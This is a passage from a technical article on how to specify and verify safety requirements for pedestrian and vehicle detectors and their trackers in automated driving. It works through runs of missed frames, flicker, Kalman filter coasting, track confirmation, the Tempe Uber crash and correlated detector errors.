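SMIRK's wording applies the 99% to sequences of five images. Suppose a test contains 100 encounters, each with one pedestrian in view for 60 frames. Each encounter contains 56 overlapping five-image sequences, for a total of 5,600, and the requirement allows up to 56 of these to contain two or more misses.

A detector could use this allowance by missing one of the 100 pedestrians in every frame, which makes all 56 windows of that encounter bad and no others. Another detector could miss the pedestrian in two frames of each of 56 encounters, in the pattern MHHHM. Only one window in each of those encounters contains both misses, so this also produces 56 bad windows. Both detectors satisfy the requirement in exactly 99% of windows, but a vehicle relying on the first would hit the pedestrian it never detected.

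Counting encounters does not solve the problem. If 99% of encounters had to be free of bad windows, the detector that misses one pedestrian in every frame would pass, because 99 of its 100 encounters are clean. The detector with scattered misses would fail with only 44 clean encounters, although its misses would probably do no harm.

If the 99% applied to each pedestrian separately, both detectors would fail. One bad window in 56 is 1.8%, more than the 1% allowed, so every pedestrian's string would have to be free of bad windows. With encounters this short, the requirement would be as absolute as the one it was meant to relax.

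A cap on the percentage of bad windows or encounters limits how often violations happen, but not how long the worst one lasts. A requirement that tolerates some bad windows therefore also needs a limit on consecutive misses that applies to every encounter.

### How SMIRK tested the requirement

Borg and colleagues tested the detector on simulated recordings held out from training and taken from a stationary car. They counted rolling windows, starting a new one at each frame. With separate blocks of five frames, they would have overlooked the adjacent misses in HHHHM MHHHH (H for a hit, M for a miss), because the two misses fall in different blocks.

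A pedestrian counted as missed only if the detector reported no box at all. A badly placed box counted as a false detection, but there were few of these within 80 metres.

The detector alone passed, with 201 bad windows out of 152,395 (0.13%). But it produced too many false detections, so SMIRK also needs an anomaly detector, which rejects images that do not resemble the training data. With this addition, 3,499 of 152,090 windows were bad (2.3%). Borg and colleagues report that the requirement was met, because their results tables use a limit of 3% bad windows, but the complete component failed the requirement as they wrote it, which sets the limit at 1%.

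Its per-frame miss rate does not reveal this. The component missed 2,972 of about 152,200 frames with a pedestrian within 80 metres, or 2.0%, well below the 3.3% that should have been good enough. Independent errors at this rate would have made about 0.4% of the windows bad. The actual share was six times as high because the misses were clustered.

The misses were also concentrated on one person. The recordings show a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The anomaly detector raised the number of frames in which the component missed the construction worker from 54 to 2,600, but raised the number for the businesswoman only from 74 to 87. Misses of the businesswoman and the child could account for at most 952 of the bad windows, so at least 2,547 came from misses of the construction worker, or about 5% of his windows. If the limit had applied to each pedestrian separately,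 the component would have failed for him even at 3%.

Once SMIRK's anomaly detector has rejected an object, the system keeps rejecting it whatever later frames contain, so in operation one wrong rejection causes a run of misses for the rest of the encounter. The share of bad windows does not distinguish such a run from scattered pairs of misses.

A detection deadline might have been a more natural requirement for an emergency brake, since the system first has to start braking. SMIRK's requirements don't include one, but Borg and colleagues measured the delay. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, the system started braking at the first possible frame every time. It avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car.

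### Flicker

A detector flickers if it finds an object, loses it and finds it again in quick succession. The string HMHMHMHM contains no two misses in a row, so it meets every run limit that tolerates a single miss. In the stopped-car case, the tracker would bridge each gap. But if the detections reach the controller without enough smoothing, the car may repeatedly brake and release.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* measured this effect in simulations in December 2025. The study defined oscillation as repeated switches between accelerating and decelerating, by more than 2 m/s², within 1.5 seconds. When detections alternated from frame to frame, braking oscillated in 52.4% of runs, and in 61.2% when another vehicle cut in ahead. With normal perception, it did not oscillate in any run. Average jerk, the rate at which acceleration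 changes, was 2.7 times as high as normal.

The vehicle had a simple tracker and rule-based controllers, so the percentages may not apply to other vehicles. They still show that short gaps can be hazardous even if no single gap is long enough to cause a collision. A driver behind a car that brakes and releases several times a second cannot easily judge what it will do next.

Flicker therefore needs its own limit, for example on the number of changes between H and M in any ten frames. HMHMHMHMHM has nine changes and HHMMMMMMMM has only one, so this limit would reject the flicker but accept the persistent miss. A run limit of three would do the opposite. A window requirement of at most one miss in any five consecutive frames rules out both, since it allows no two misses in a row and at most four changes in ten frames, but it also rejects many detectors that a good tracker could make safe.

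Another remedy is to smooth the controller's output. In the simulations, limiting how quickly the braking command could change stopped the oscillation in 78.5% of the affected runs. Delaying the response to new detections is riskier. The study also tested a rule that an obstacle must be present for three successive frames before emergency braking can start, which reduced false emergency braking by 63.7% when perception reported nonexistent obstacles. But a flickering detector never detects a real obstacle in three successive frames, so the emergency brake would never engage if the rule counted raw detections.

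## What a tracker changes

The tracker usually applies rules such as "present for three successive frames". It determines which detections and misses affect the planner, so the same sequence can be harmless with one tracker and dangerous with another.

### From detections to tracks

Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a camera system that looks for other aircraft in flight. Daedalean, a Swiss company, developed it and studied it with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). A neural network marks aircraft in each image, and a tracker turns these detections into tracks. A track is a series of detections that should all come from one object. Many trackers for road vehicles follow the same steps for each frame:

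1. Prediction: the tracker calculates where each known object should be by now, usually from its last position and speed. It subtracts the movement of its own aircraft or vehicle, because otherwise a stationary object would appear to move.
2. Association: it matches the new detections to the predicted positions.
3. Update: it uses each matched detection to correct the object's position and speed.
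4. Confirmation: a detection that matches no track starts a tentative one, which the tracker does not yet report. The track becomes confirmed after M detections in N frames, for example 3 in 5.
5. Coasting: if a confirmed track has no matching detection, the tracker continues it by prediction alone. Daedalean's tracker labels such a position "extrapolated" instead of "measured".
6. Deletion: the tracker removes tentative tracks that fail to reach M detections, and confirmed tracks that go without a detection for too many frames.

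### Position error during a gap

A common method for prediction and update is the Kalman filter. It keeps an estimate x, here the position and speed of a car ahead, and a matrix P that describes the uncertainty of that estimate. The prediction for the next frame is

x⁻ = Fx and P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q.

If the filter assumes constant velocity, F adds one frame's travel to the position and leaves the speed unchanged. Q adds uncertainty because the car may accelerate. When a detection z arrives, the update is

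K = P⁻Hᵀ(HP⁻Hᵀ + R)⁻¹, x = x⁻ + K(z − Hx⁻) and P = (I − KH)P⁻.

H selects the position, which is all the detector measures. I is the identity matrix, and R is the variance of the measurement error. K sets how far the new measurement moves the estimate. A noisy detector has a large R and therefore a small K.

Suppose the detector measures the car's position ten times a second with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The model allows for a random acceleration with a standard deviation of 3 m/s², drawn independently for each frame. After a few seconds of unbroken detections, K settles at 0.36 for position and 0.8 for speed. If the next measurement then puts the car a metre farther away than predicted, the filter moves its position estimate by 0.36 metres and raises its speed estimate by 0.8 m/s. The updated estimates have standard deviations of 0.18 metres and 0.6 m/s.

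During a gap in detections, the filter can only predict. After t seconds, the variance of the position is approximately

0.032 + 0.144t + 0.36t² + 0.3t³.

The first term is the variance at the last detection. The middle terms come from the error in the estimated speed, which shifts the predicted position further in every frame. The last term comes from possible accelerations during the gap.

| Time since last detection | Standard deviation of position | Standard deviation of speed | Actual position error if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² |
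|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.18 m | 0.60 m/s | 0 m |
| 0.3 s | 0.34 m | 0.79 m/s | 0.36 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.48 m | 0.90 m/s | 1.00 m |
| 0.9 s | 0.82 m | 1.08 m/s | 3.24 m |

At ten frames a second, a 0.9-second gap between detections contains eight misses, the most a track can survive in a row if the tracker deletes it at the ninth. Over that gap, the standard deviation of the position more than quadruples, to 0.82 metres, which is still small for a vehicle that plans to stop four metres short.

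The last column of the table is more worrying. It excludes errors from before the gap and shows only the effect of the braking, which starts at the last detection. After 0.9 seconds, the car ahead is 3.24 metres closer and 7.2 m/s slower than predicted. The filter's uncertainty does not cover this error because the model treats acceleration as noise that mostly cancels out, whereas a driver who brakes hard keeps braking. A stopped car fits the constant-velocity model exactly, so the nine-miss margin in that case may not apply to moving traffic.

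The gap also makes association harder. A tracker commonly matches a detection to a track if it lies within about three standard deviations of the predicted position, combining prediction and measurement error. In this example, that limit is 1.1 metres after one frame and 2.6 metres after 0.9 seconds. The wider limit makes it easier to match a detection to the wrong object, such as when two pedestrians walk a metre apart, but it still excludes the braking car, which is 3.24 metres from its predicted position. The tracker would start a tentative track for the car and continue to report the old one, which is still moving away at the old speed.

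### How much prediction can replace

Henning, Buchholz and Dietmayer (2023), in *The Impact of Frame-Dropping on Performance and Energy Consumption for Multi-Object Tracking*, tested how well a tracker fills the gaps when the detector runs on only some of the lidar frames to save energy. To separate the tracker's performance from the detector's, they also gave the tracker the correct boxes for the kept frames and let it predict the boxes for the dropped ones. The test covered cars in 11 recorded sequences.

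| Share of frames with detections | Time between detections at 10 frames a second | Overall tracking score (HOTA) | Precision of positions (MOTP) | Score for finding and identifying objects (MOTA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 s | 98.0 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| 50% | 0.2 s | 90.3 | 94.9 | 93.4 |
| 25% | 0.4 s | 72.8 | 91.5 | 68.4 |
| 10% | 1.0 s | 56.7 | 87.0 | 44.3 |

The positions stayed fairly accurate even with a full second between detections. The other scores fell much further, partly because prediction works only for objects the tracker is already following. A car that came into view during a gap was missing until the next frame with detections.

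The overall score fell from 77.9 to 72.6 when a real detector, PV-RCNN, processed only every other frame. Henning and colleagues adjusted the tracker to these regular gaps. A detector's own misses are irregular and not known in advance, so the results probably overstate how well a tracker would handle them.

### Confirmation uses up the tolerance time

Confirmation keeps the vehicle from braking for every shadow or reflection that the detector mistakes for a car, but it also delays the reaction to real cars. In the earlier example, the vehicle approaching at 40 km/h that has not yet detected the stopped car is certain to receive only eight frames in time to brake.

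Suppose the tracker confirms a track after M detections in eight frames. The detector finds the real car in 80% of frames, and at some other spot on the road it reports a car that does not exist in 5% of frames. If all frames are independent, the probability of at least M detections in eight frames is

Σ C(8, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ, summed from k = M to 8,

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of eight. For the real car p is 0.8, and for the false one it is 0.05.

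| M | Probability of confirming the false car within eight frames | Misses of the real car that the vehicle can afford | Probability that the real car is still unconfirmed after eight frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 7 | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 6 | 0.008% |
| 3 | 0.58% | 5 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.037% | 4 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.0015% | 3 | 5.6% |

Raising M from 3 to 5 makes false tracks almost 400 times rarer, but the tracker fails to confirm the real car in time in about one approach in 18, instead of one in 800. At 50 km/h, not even one frame is certain to arrive in time, so no value of M is safe. The vehicle has to drive more slowly or detect the car from farther away.

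A low M has a drawback even if the detector never reports a false object, because the tracker needs several detections to estimate speed accurately. With position errors of 0.3 metres at ten frames a second, a line fitted to three successive detections gives a speed estimate with a standard deviation of 2.1 m/s. Five detections reduce this to 0.95 m/s. If the detector loses the object immediately after the third detection, a speed error of 2.1 m/s puts the predicted position off by 1.9 metres after 0.9 seconds. A new track therefore cannot safely coast for as long as an established one.

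Coasting also prolongs false tracks. Once the tracker has confirmed one, it may report a nonexistent car for up to 0.9 seconds after the last false detection. It may also keep reporting a real car for that long after the car has turned off the road or left the field of view. Deleting tracks sooner would shorten these errors, but the tracker could then coast through fewer missed detections.

### Ten frames in 15

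Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, chose values for M and N to study hardware faults. They simulated what happens to a detector when one bit in the computer's memory is permanently stuck at 1. A tracker can smooth out a single bad frame, so they looked for false or missing objects that persisted for at least 10 of 15 successive frames. The 15 comes from a critical reaction time of about half a second:

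0.5 s × 30 frames per second = 15 frames.

The tolerance time was estimated for a false object, and the same setting was used for missed objects. But braking unnecessarily and failing to brake are different hazards and need not have the same tolerance time.

The half-second does not explain why M is 10 either. As a window requirement, the rule allows up to nine misses in any 15 frames. The longest permitted run of misses is nine frames, or 0.3 seconds, well within the half-second. But a detector could repeat nine misses and six hits indefinitely without breaking the rule, while finding the object in only 40% of frames. A tracker that used the same setting to confirm new objects would need at least ten frames, a third of a second, before reporting one.

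Qutub and colleagues allow a false object to persist through frames in which the detector does not report it, like a coasting track. They do not apply coasting to misses, so a frame in which the detector finds the object again does not count as part of the persistent miss.

Researchers injected 1,000 faults into a network's intermediate results and another 1,000 into its stored weights, and tested each fault on a 126-frame video. After adjusting for the bits they had excluded from the injections, they estimated that 1.8% of faults in the intermediate results and 3% of those in the weights would cause persistent false objects. Persistent misses were much less likely. If the fault hit the most significant bit of a weight, the probability of a persistent false object was 96%. Requiring M detections before the tracker confirms an object does not help against such faults, because the false detections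 recur in frame after frame and will meet the requirement however large M is.

### A finite error can still be too large

If a Kalman filter is tracking an unstable system and too few measurements arrive, its expected error variance grows without limit. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli et al., 2004) showed that this happens when the probability of a measurement arriving is below a critical value.

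The simplest case is a single quantity that is multiplied by a in every frame, apart from some noise, where a is greater than 1. Each missing measurement then multiplies the error variance by a². If measurements arrive independently with probability λ, a run of n misses has probability (1 − λ)ⁿ and multiplies the variance by a²ⁿ. The expected variance therefore stays finite only if

(1 − λ)a² < 1, or λ > 1 − 1/a².

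For an error that grows by 10% per frame, a is 1.1 and the threshold is 17.4%.

The result assumes a linear model with known noise and measurements that arrive independently with the same probability in every frame. It does not account for false detections or for matches to the wrong object.

Even where these assumptions hold, the result provides little assurance for a target moving at constant velocity. In this case a is 1, so the threshold is zero. The position variance grows roughly with the cube of a gap's length, but the probability of a gap falls exponentially with its length, so the expected error is finite for any detector with some chance of finding the object in each frame.

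A detector that finds the object in 1% of frames meets this condition. At ten frames a second, it takes an average of ten seconds to find the object again. After ten seconds without a detection, the position estimate from the filter in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 18 metres. This is finite, but too large to be useful to a car that plans to stop four metres from an obstacle.

### Leaving time to classical software

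The network in Daedalean's traffic detection system has no memory. It receives a 512 by 512 pixel crop of a 12-megapixel image and returns a box, a category and a confidence score for each aircraft it finds. Conventional software with no learned parts does the tracking.

EASA and Daedalean chose this division in their joint project, which ended in 2021. Cima and colleagues consider it good practice to keep the part of a system that performs complex, hard-to-guarantee functions as small as possible, and they contrast this with end-to-end designs. Learned trackers exist, but a conventional one makes the safety analysis easier.

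They also rely on filtering to keep errors from accumulating over time. At ten frames a second, a network that gets one frame in a million wrong makes an error about every 28 hours. This would be unacceptable if any single error could cause an accident, but a tracker can filter out isolated errors.

A disadvantage of this division is that motion cannot help the network detect an object. Cima and colleagues show an image in which a helicopter occupies a single pixel. Its movement over several frames might distinguish it from the background, but the network processes only one image at a time, and the tracker receives only what the network has already detected.

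The filter also depends on the network's errors having a mean of zero, a known covariance and no correlation from frame to frame. If the network always places an object a metre too far away, the filter will settle on that wrong position and report a small uncertainty. Cima and colleagues would correct such systematic errors through the training data or, if that fails, identify the conditions in which they occur and deal with those conditions separately.

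*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a landing system that divides the work in the same way, which Daedalean studied with the US Federal Aviation Administration. The network estimates the runway's geometry from one image at a time, and a Kalman filter combines the resulting aircraft positions with a model of the aircraft's movement. In simulated approaches, the filter removed much of the noise and left no large outliers.

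However, the simulation drew an independent error for every frame. In the recorded approaches, the errors took about three seconds to become uncorrelated. At ten frames a second, 30 successive measurements would carry about as much information as one independent measurement, and a filter that treated them as independent would greatly underestimate its uncertainty. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a complete analysis should account for this correlation, for example by using a filter designed for correlated errors.

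The effect of the tracker on the traffic detection system's failure rate is not public. The public version of EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* omits the section that analyses the tracker, citing confidentiality. For the general argument, Cima and colleagues refer to chapter 9 of the first CoDANN report, from 2020, which combines guarantees for the network with filtering to obtain guarantees for the filtered output.

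Balduzzi and colleagues analyze their runway tracker and compare this analysis to the omitted section. They start from the network's probabilities of missing a runway and of reporting a false one, and derive measures for the network and tracker together. One of these is the mean time between interruptions in the system's lock on the runway, which is more informative about persistent failures than a per-frame error rate.

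### Tempe: tracked until the crash

In the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicle hit a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report states that the driving system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash. But each time the system reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path.

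| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's path |
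| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the test vehicle's path |

The vehicle was travelling at about 20 m/s. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Within these limits, a full stop takes about 42 metres, so braking had to begin about 2.1 seconds before the impact. This left the system about 3.5 seconds after first detecting the pedestrian to determine that she was crossing, but it took 4.4 seconds.

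Requiring the system to keep an object's history when its class changes could have revealed the problem, but keeping the history might not have been enough. The system classified her as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, long enough to build up a new history. It still predicted that she would travel along the next lane, because it assumed that a bicycle in a traffic lane follows that lane. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

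After recognising the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, the system delayed its response again, suppressing braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to intervene. By then, it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms, which is also the reason for requiring more detections before confirming a track.

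After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through the new version, which classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. The new version included other changes, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping earlier positions.

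### Dividing the requirement between detector and tracker

Without a tracker, the detector in the stopped-car case must never miss the car five times in a row while the vehicle is braking. Adding a tracker makes the requirement depend on whether the tracker has already confirmed the car.

Before confirmation, the detector has to find the car in at least M of the eight frames that are certain to arrive in time. Once the vehicle is tracking the car, the detector has to keep each run of misses short enough. Suppose the tracker deletes a track after D misses and needs M detections in a row to report the car again. The brakes then stay off for every miss after the first D, and for another M − 1 frames while the tracker confirms the new track. The vehicle can tolerate four such frames, so the longest safe run is

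D + 5 − M.

For D = 9 and M = 1, this gives the 13 misses calculated earlier. For M = 3, the limit is 11.

A large D seems better under the formula, which assumes that the predicted position remains accurate. The detector's position errors must therefore also be small and average close to zero. A box half a metre out of place may do little harm in one frame, but errors of that size in successive frames can make the tracker's speed estimate wrong, which does more harm the longer the tracker coasts.

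False detections also need a different limit. An isolated false detection never reaches the planner if M is at least 2, so the requirement should limit how often the detector reports the same nonexistent object M times in N frames.

The tracker needs requirements of its own:

- It must report a real object within a stated time after the first detection.
- It must coast for at least D misses, keeping the position error below a stated limit even if the object brakes or turns as hard as the operating conditions allow.
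- It must delete a track within a stated time after the object has gone.
- It must keep a single track for each object, including its history, when the class changes. Cima and colleagues already require a unique track for each aircraft for as long as it is in view.
- It must tell the planner which positions are extrapolated and how uncertain they are.

The limits on coasting and deletion can conflict because, when detections stop, the tracker often cannot distinguish an object that has left from one that the detector is missing. If the tracker must coast for 0.9 seconds to be safe, engineers cannot also require the vehicle to stop reacting to a departed object within half a second, unless another sensor can confirm that the road is clear.

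Engineers can test a tracker without images by giving it artificial sequences of hits, misses and position errors. Balduzzi and colleagues tested their filter with artificial position errors and point out that simulating more approaches takes almost no effort. The results are useful only if the artificial errors follow one another in the same way as the real detector's errors.

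## How dependence between errors changes the arithmetic

The easiest way to generate an artificial error sequence is to decide each frame separately, as if by tossing a weighted coin. The same assumption supports a tempting argument for safety:

1. Tests show that the detector misses a relevant object in a share p of frames.
2. Errors are independent, so a miss in one frame does not change the probability of a miss in the next.
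3. The probability of k misses in a row is therefore pᵏ.
4. An accident needs at least k misses in a row, so accidents are about as rare as pᵏ.

For a miss rate of 6.7% and a run of 14 misses, pᵏ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁷. At ten frames a second, such a run would begin about once every 90 million years of watching a car continuously.

Engineers can measure p, and step 3 follows from the first two, but step 2 is the weak point. Two successive frames show the same car from almost the same distance in the same light, and the same network processes both. If the network missed the car because of an unusual shape or a dark, poorly reflecting surface, the next frame, a tenth of a second later, will show the same shape and surface.

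### The probability step in the stopped-car case

Salay and colleagues needed to get from a per-frame miss rate to the probability of 14 misses, the number their braking analysis had identified as dangerous. They tested PointPillars, a lidar detector, on frames from KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe. It missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames, and in 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, they added 2.58 standard errors to each rate. For the ordinary frames, this gives

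0.052 + 2.58 × √(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 1,479) = 0.067.

The bound for crowded scenes is 0.110. They then assumed independent misses and calculated the probability of at least 14 among the 55 frames of the longest approach:

Σ C(55, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55.

The result is 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ for crowded ones. Their average, weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, is 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous approach in 10,000.

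Crowded scenes contribute 89% of this total, although they make up at most 4.3% of approaches. The detector missed a slightly smaller share of frames in crowded scenes than in others, even though Salay and colleagues expected it to do worse there. The bound is high because the sample is small, so three missed frames out of 67 largely determine the final figure.

The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it counts any 14 misses during the approach, whether or not they are consecutive. If misses are independent, the probability of an unbroken run of 14 is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Nearly all of the calculated risk therefore comes from scattered misses, most of which the tracker would bridge.

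This caution does not help if the misses are dependent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence suits typical cars but not unusual ones, for which one miss probably means that all later detections will fail too. They suggest a separate formula for such cars. If the detector never finds a share u of cars, the probability of a dangerous approach is at least u, however well it detects the others. For u to stay within the calculated 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, at most about one car in 87,000 can be of this kind, and a test on 1,479 frames cannot show that the share is so small.

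They also explain when independence is more plausible. When it is raining, the rain may disturb successive position measurements independently, whereas a car's reflectance affects every frame in the same way. They handle rain by calculating a separate probability for each condition.

Averaging the miss rate over conditions would be a mistake even if misses were independent within each condition. Suppose it rains 10% of the time and the detector misses 40% of frames in rain and 3% otherwise. The overall miss rate is again 6.7%, but runs of at least 14 misses begin almost five billion times as often as they would if misses were independent at that overall rate.

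### Three detectors that miss 6.7% of frames

Much depends on the pattern of misses. In an example with assumed values, three detectors each miss a car in 6.7% of frames.

For the independent detector, a run of at least 14 misses begins when a hit precedes 14 misses. The probability of this at any given frame is

(1 − p)p¹⁴ = 0.933 × 0.067¹⁴ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The persistent detector follows a two-state Markov chain, in which the probability of a miss depends only on whether the previous frame was a hit or a miss. Suppose that after a miss, the next frame is also a miss with probability b = 0.9. Runs then last ten frames on average. Over time, as many runs begin as end. In any frame, a run ends with probability p(1 − b), so a new one begins equally often. Its first miss must then lead to 13 more:

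p(1 − b)b¹³ = 0.067 × 0.1 × 0.9¹³ = 1.7 × 10⁻³.

For the mixed detector, 1% of cars are invisible and the others produce independent misses. To keep the overall rate at 6.7%, it must miss each of the other cars in a share q of frames, where

0.01 + 0.99q = 0.067, so q = 0.058.

An invisible car produces one run of misses that lasts the whole encounter. If every encounter has 55 frames, runs of at least 14 therefore begin at a rate of 0.01 ÷ 55 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ per frame. Long runs for the other cars are too rare to affect this figure.

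| Detector | Runs of at least 14 misses that begin per frame | Probability of such a run in 55 frames | Probability of missing the car in all 55 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁵ |
| Persistent | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 8.6% | 0.023% |
| Mixed | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The persistent detector produces a run of 14 about once a minute. The value of 0.9 is an assumption, but a much weaker dependence would also invalidate the argument from pᵏ. With b = 0.5, a run of 14 would still begin about once every seven hours.

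If the tracker can bridge one more miss, dangerous runs become 15 times rarer for the independent detector but only 10% rarer for the persistent one. To make them ten times rarer for the persistent detector, the tracker would have to coast for another 22 frames, and its predicted positions would get worse over that time. Bridging more misses doesn't help with an invisible car, because the tracker never has a track to continue.

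Which of the two dependent detectors is more dangerous depends on how long an error the vehicle can tolerate. Runs of 14 erroneous frames are more common with the persistent detector. Runs of about 30 are equally common with both, and longer runs are more common with the mixed detector.

Dependence affects false detections too. In the earlier confirmation example, a tracker that required five detections in eight frames confirmed the false car with a probability of 0.0015%. If each false detection leads to another with probability 0.9, that probability rises to at least 4%. It is at least 6% if the tracker requires only three detections, so the stricter rule helps very little.

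### Isolated errors and weak regions

Cima and colleagues give two reasons why a network may make a large error in a frame. The frame may be an isolated point where the network behaves badly, and changing a single pixel might correct the output. The next frame differs slightly, so another error is no more likely than usual. Alternatively, the frame may lie in a region of the input space where training data were scarce or the task is harder. The next frame is probably in the same region, so another error is more likely.

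They associate isolated errors with aleatory uncertainty (randomness in the data) and weak regions with epistemic uncertainty (gaps in what the network has learned). The distinction matters for filtering because the Kalman filter assumes uncorrelated errors, and errors in weak regions are correlated.

Statistical guarantees for a trained network do not rule out weak regions. Under the guarantee that Cima and colleagues describe, the average error on new data is at most the average error during development plus a margin that shrinks as the dataset grows. The mixed detector could satisfy such a guarantee, since its invisible cars add only one percentage point to the miss rate. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to also examine averages over subsets of the operating conditions. But these averages will reveal a weak region only if somebody chooses a subset that isolates it.

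They also suggest treating successive images as repeated measurements of the same thing and using the spread of the outputs to indicate the network's uncertainty. This could catch isolated errors, but in a weak region the outputs may agree closely and all be wrong.

Software engineers had described the same problem decades earlier. In *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*, Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues studied control programs that run the same computation repeatedly. Such a program reads physical quantities that change gradually, so its inputs follow a trajectory through the input space. The researchers expected failures in successive runs to be correlated as a result. Since the controlled plant usually survives a short burst of errors, they argued that a system failure has to be defined over several iterations.

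*Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis* (Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico, 1994) cites experiments and theory showing that the inputs on which a program fails form contiguous regions. A sequence of inputs that enters such a region produces failures until it leaves. The paper's model calculates the probability of completing a fixed-length mission when several failures, each harmless alone, may together end it.

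The length of a run of missed frames depends on how the vehicles move as well as on the network. Suppose a detector cannot find cars between 25 and 30 metres away. If a vehicle using it approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h, it crosses this range in 0.45 seconds, and the detector misses the car in four or five frames. If the vehicle instead follows another car at a steady 27 metres, the detector misses that car for as long as the vehicle keeps that distance.

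An experiment on momentary misses suggests that a real detector could behave in this way. In *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) found that the score of a detected object dropped and then recovered in the next frame in a few per cent of about 8,000 frames from 73 videos. Blur, occlusion, cluttered backgrounds and similar causes accounted for 60 to 70% of the cases.

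Another 20 to 30% came from the design of the detectors, which start from a fixed set of boxes, called anchors, and adjust them to fit the objects. Hosoya and colleagues resized an image in steps of about 2% and showed that the score can drop when an object's size falls between two anchors. A moving object soon grows or shrinks past that size, so the miss is brief. A car at a constant distance might stay at that size, which would cause a long run of misses. The researchers reduced the problem by changing how training assigns anchors to objects.

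### Evidence from sensors and detectors

In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (2017), Berk, Kroll and colleagues reject the usual binomial and Poisson models for car sensors because both require independent errors and a constant error rate. They separate the causes of errors by duration. Gusts of rain, low sun and poorly reflecting objects typically affect a sensor for a few seconds and make successive errors dependent. General weather conditions last for minutes or hours and change the error rate itself. They warn that anyone who ignores dependence could severely underestimate the probability of even two errors in a row.

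Errors can also be dependent between sensors. Berk and colleagues analyse a system that fails when more than half of its sensors err at once. They find that road testing can demonstrate the reliability of such a system if the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent. Redundancy helps less if the same rain impairs several sensors.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, built dependence into a tracker. Each tracked object has a hidden state, detectable or not detectable, which changes over time as a Markov chain. In one KITTI recording, the detector lost a car for three frames, probably because it was far away and black surfaces absorb lidar pulses. The tracker had been 99.9% certain that the car existed. If misses occur independently 5% of the time, three in a row have a probability of 0.0125%, and the tracker's confidence falls to

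(0.05³ × 0.999) ÷ (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) = 0.11.

In a chain where the effect of the previous state halves at every frame, the confidence is still 0.875. The three misses are about 56 times as probable as they would be if errors were independent, so they are much weaker evidence that the car has gone. A tracker that wrongly assumes independence may drop a car that the detector has only temporarily missed.

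Motro and Ghosh found that allowing for persistent errors notably improved tracking with all three detectors they tried. They also modelled persistent false detections, reasoning that most come from stationary features seen from a particular viewpoint. The improvement is indirect evidence that the errors are dependent, but it does not provide the distribution of run lengths that a safety calculation needs.

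The clustered misses in SMIRK's tests and the slowly changing position errors in Balduzzi and colleagues' landing recordings are more direct evidence.

Researchers have also begun to compare detectors by their longest gaps. *Following the Flow* (2026) does so for small objects seen by event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole images. It divides each object's longest run of misses by the time the object was present, which gives a value between 0 and 1. This makes objects with long and short recordings comparable, but a safety requirement needs the gap in seconds, and a value of 0.1 could mean two seconds in a 20-second recording or a tenth of a second in a one-second recording.

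### Lane centring: from 143 frames to an accuracy of 0.889

Engineers who start with a requirement on a sequence of frames can still lose that requirement when they translate it for the network's developers. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) considers a car that keeps itself centred in its lane at 31 m/s on a US highway. A network finds the lane markings in each camera image, and a lane tracker uses them to estimate the car's sideways position.

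| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The probability of leaving the safe area is below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The sideways position error stays above 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row; the permitted failure probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
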